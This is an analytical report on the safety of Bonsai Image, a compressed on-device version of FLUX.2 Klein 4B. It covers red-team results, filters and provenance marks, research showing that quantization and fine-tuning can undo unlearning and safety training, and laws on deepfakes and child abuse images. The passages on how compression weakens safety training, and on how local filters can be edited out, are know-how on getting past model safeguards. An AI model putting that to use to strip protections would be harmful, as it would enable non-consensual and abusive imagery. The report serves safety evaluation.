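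Even with the pictures removed, a model can combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful picture. Black Forest Labs therefore fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, mainly child abuse images and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The training covered text-only requests and requests to change an uploaded photograph.

An outside firm, Cinder, tested the FLUX.2 models at several stages of development, along with open models from other companies. It used about 3,800 prompts in total, and people classified the results. According to Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the five released FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, and the Klein models had the fewest. Safety fine-tuning had reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions.

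These results are encouraging, but Black Forest Labs paid for the tests and published only rates relative to the worst model tested, Hunyuan Image 3.0. Such rates don't show how often Klein produced a harmful picture, because a model can be ten times better than its rivals and still fail fairly often if the rivals are bad enough.

The tests also didn't cover models that others modify after release. Black Forest Labs mentions this limit when discussing people who deliberately try to undo the safeguards, and it expects that to be harder than with other models. PrismML wasn't trying to undo the safeguards, but Bonsai Image is also a modified model, so Cinder's results don't automatically apply to it.

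Bonsai Image is safer than the original in one respect. PrismML's software doesn't accept pictures as input, so a user can't give it a photograph of a real person and ask for a sexualised version. Such requests were a large part of what Cinder tested. PrismML doesn't present the lack of image editing as a safety measure.

### Filters and provenance marks

Black Forest Labs publishes filters with the code for Klein. The filters check inputs and outputs for sexual content and for "protected content", which presumably means copyrighted or trademarked material. The licence for the 9B model requires users to run filters or review pictures by hand. Black Forest Labs only encourages these checks for the 4B model, which has the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

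The 4B card also lists forbidden uses of the model "and its derivatives", including harassment and non-consensual intimate images. But it states that nothing in the card changes the licence, so the list is more like a request than a binding condition.

Provenance marks help others recognise a picture as AI-generated, but they don't prevent someone from making a harmful one. The two common kinds are invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata. A watermark slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that software can detect but people can't see. C2PA metadata is a signed record, attached to the file, of where the picture came from. The signature reveals tampering, but a screenshot of the picture doesn't include the record. A watermark can survive a screenshot, although heavy editing may destroy it.

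Black Forest Labs includes an optional watermark in its FLUX.2 code and recommends that developers add C2PA metadata. On its own servers, it signs the metadata of pictures that customers download. Signing reliably is harder on the user's device because the signing key has to be there too. Unless special hardware protects the key, someone could extract it and use it to sign other pictures.

PrismML doesn't mention filters, watermarks or safety tests in its model card, documentation, launch post or press release, and CatchNip's copy of the setup guide doesn't mention them either. The software could still contain a filter, but PrismML runs the model with its own version of MFLUX on Macs and with Gemlite on Nvidia cards, so it wouldn't automatically include the filters and watermark in Black Forest Labs' code.

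A filter in the Mac or PC version would mostly prevent accidents and casual misuse, since the code is open and users can change it. A filter would be more effective in Bonsai Studio, the iPhone app, because users can't easily alter iPhone apps. Apple also reviews apps before admitting them to its store and can remove them later, which gives it some of the control a server operator would have.

### Whether compression weakens the safety training

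Safety fine-tuning may change each weight only slightly, and rounding can erase slight changes. Suppose fine-tuning lowers one weight in a binary group from 0.30 to 0.26. Plain rounding turns both values into +s, where s is a scale averaged over the group's 128 weights, so the change lowers s by only 0.0003. If this happens throughout the network, the compressed model may behave more like the model before its safety training.

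Researchers have found this effect in language models. Developers sometimes use a process called unlearning to make a finished model "forget" something, such as private or dangerous information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that quantization can bring the forgotten knowledge back. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reported that, in one test with news articles, models at full precision retained an average of 13% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression to 4 bits, they had 54%.

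Unlearning can survive rounding if it changes the weights enough. The 2024 paper therefore proposes a higher learning rate, applied only to the most relevant parts of the network so that the rest keeps working.

There is less evidence on image models. *RAZOR* (2026) tested unlearning in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions but doesn't make pictures. The results were worse at 8 bits and worst at 4 bits, especially for methods that had changed the whole network rather than selected layers.

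In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) tested an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. They removed sexual content and then lowered the precision from 32 to 16 bits. At both precisions, the content returned for about 1% or less of ordinary test prompts and for about 4 to 5% of prompts designed to bring it back. This supports their method, but PrismML started at 16 bits and reduced the weights to binary or ternary values. There seem to be no published tests of this kind on an image generator with such weights.

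PrismML probably retrained the network instead of only rounding its weights, which could help or hurt the safeguards. If it trained Bonsai Image to imitate FLUX.2 Klein 4B, the compressed model had a safety-trained teacher. But a student model learns its teacher's behaviour best on the kinds of prompts used in training. If those prompts were all harmless, the training would not have directly taught Bonsai Image how its teacher responds to a harmful request.

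*SPQR* (2025) found that many safety methods for image generators became much weaker after ordinary fine-tuning, even when no one was trying to remove the safeguards. Afterward, some previously safe models produced explicit pictures.

Distillation trained FLUX.2 Klein 4B to finish a picture in four steps, and Bonsai Image can still do this. PrismML's method therefore preserved at least one behaviour added after the original training on pictures. This is only weak evidence that the safety training also survived, because every prompt exercises the four-step behaviour and few exercise the safety training.

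The training data filtering is more robust, because rounding can partly undo a change to the weights but can't supply knowledge the model never had. Bonsai Image may also fail at some harmful requests because it follows prompts less accurately, but that isn't a reliable safeguard.

Repeating Cinder's text-only tests on both variants of Bonsai Image and on the original model would show how much of the safety training remains after compression. The tests would use a few thousand prompts and take much less work than developing the compression method.

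### Legal duties

Most of the relevant laws govern people and companies, so they still apply when a model runs without supervision. But they are harder to enforce because no server log records who made a picture.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of image-generating systems to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable format. This requirement applies even to the many open-source systems that the Act otherwise exempts. It would clearly cover Bonsai Studio if PrismML offers it in the EU. Whether it covers the weights alone is less clear, because the Act distinguishes a model from a complete system.

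Under the Act as passed in 2024, this duty starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a longer transition for systems put on the market before the duty starts. Bonsai Image came out in May 2026, so its deadline depends on the final transition rule. Article 50 also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the pictures are artificial, except in personal, non-professional use.

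In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers publication, so it generally doesn't apply to a picture that stays on its maker's phone. Federal law on child abuse images can also cover making or possessing realistic AI-generated ones, although courts have limited this where no real child is involved.

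UK law treats a realistic AI-generated image of child abuse much like a photograph, so making or possessing one is a crime even if nobody else sees it. In England and Wales, sharing an intimate deepfake of someone without consent is also a crime, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added an offence of creating one of an adult. In law, this closes the gap left by the Take It Down Act, but the police can enforce it only if they find out about the image.

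### Privacy and the loss of oversight

People have good reasons to want an image generator that nobody monitors. A prompt can reveal an unannounced product, an illness or a sexual interest. A hosted service handles both the prompt and the picture, and its customers have to trust it not to leak or misuse them. Bonsai Studio keeps both on the phone. PrismML also suggests the model for companies that must keep their data on their own machines or in a particular country.

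Local generation also removes the need for credits and rate limits. PrismML points out that developers introduce these because each picture from a server costs the operator money, even though people usually need several attempts to get the picture they want. On Hacker News, soerxpso wrote that every image-generating product they had seen was metered, which "severely limits the value". The only expense of running a local model is electricity, though it also drains the battery. The model works on a plane, and it keeps working if its maker goes out of business or loses interest in it.

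The same properties make misuse harder to stop. A server's operator can notice when an account keeps sending forbidden requests, and can close the account or report the user. Black Forest Labs has a reporting relationship with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for its hosted services. When the model runs locally, nobody else sees a user's failed attempts, and the user can make any number of them. Others may learn of a harmful picture only when it starts to circulate, and by then the person in it has already been harmed.

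No one can recall the model if a serious weakness turns up. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it can't fully withdraw an open model after release. It sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, but these don't affect copies on people's own computers. PrismML can't fully withdraw its model either. Trillim's *Bonsai-Image-4B-TRNQ*, a copy of the 1-bit variant converted for another company's software, would remain available if PrismML deleted its own files.

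Some people object to realistic image generators wherever they run. In the same Hacker News thread, lwansbrough asked whether making photorealistic AI images illegal would have any real downside, and flashman regretted an internet where nobody can trust what they see. Local generation makes these worries harder to address, because a ban or a rule requiring AI images to be marked is much harder to enforce on millions of phones than on a few large services.

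### How much Bonsai Image adds

Bonsai Image probably adds little to the risk from open image models. The original FLUX.2 Klein 4B had already been available for four months under the same licence, and Draw Things already ran it on iPhones. The original follows prompts better and can edit photographs. Someone looking for weak safeguards also had easier choices, judging by Cinder's results for other companies' open models.

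Relatively few people seem to have downloaded Bonsai Image 4B so far. A copy of PrismML's model card lists 925 downloads in a month for the ternary Apple build, while Black Forest Labs lists 229,349 for the undistilled FLUX.2 Klein 4B. The counts may be from different months, and PrismML's leaves out the other three builds, but the gap is too wide for either difference to matter much.

Bonsai Image does make image generation available to more people, because its smaller size suits some older phones and makes it quicker to try in a browser. That would matter more if someone applied the same degree of compression to a model that can edit photographs and has weaker safety training than Klein.
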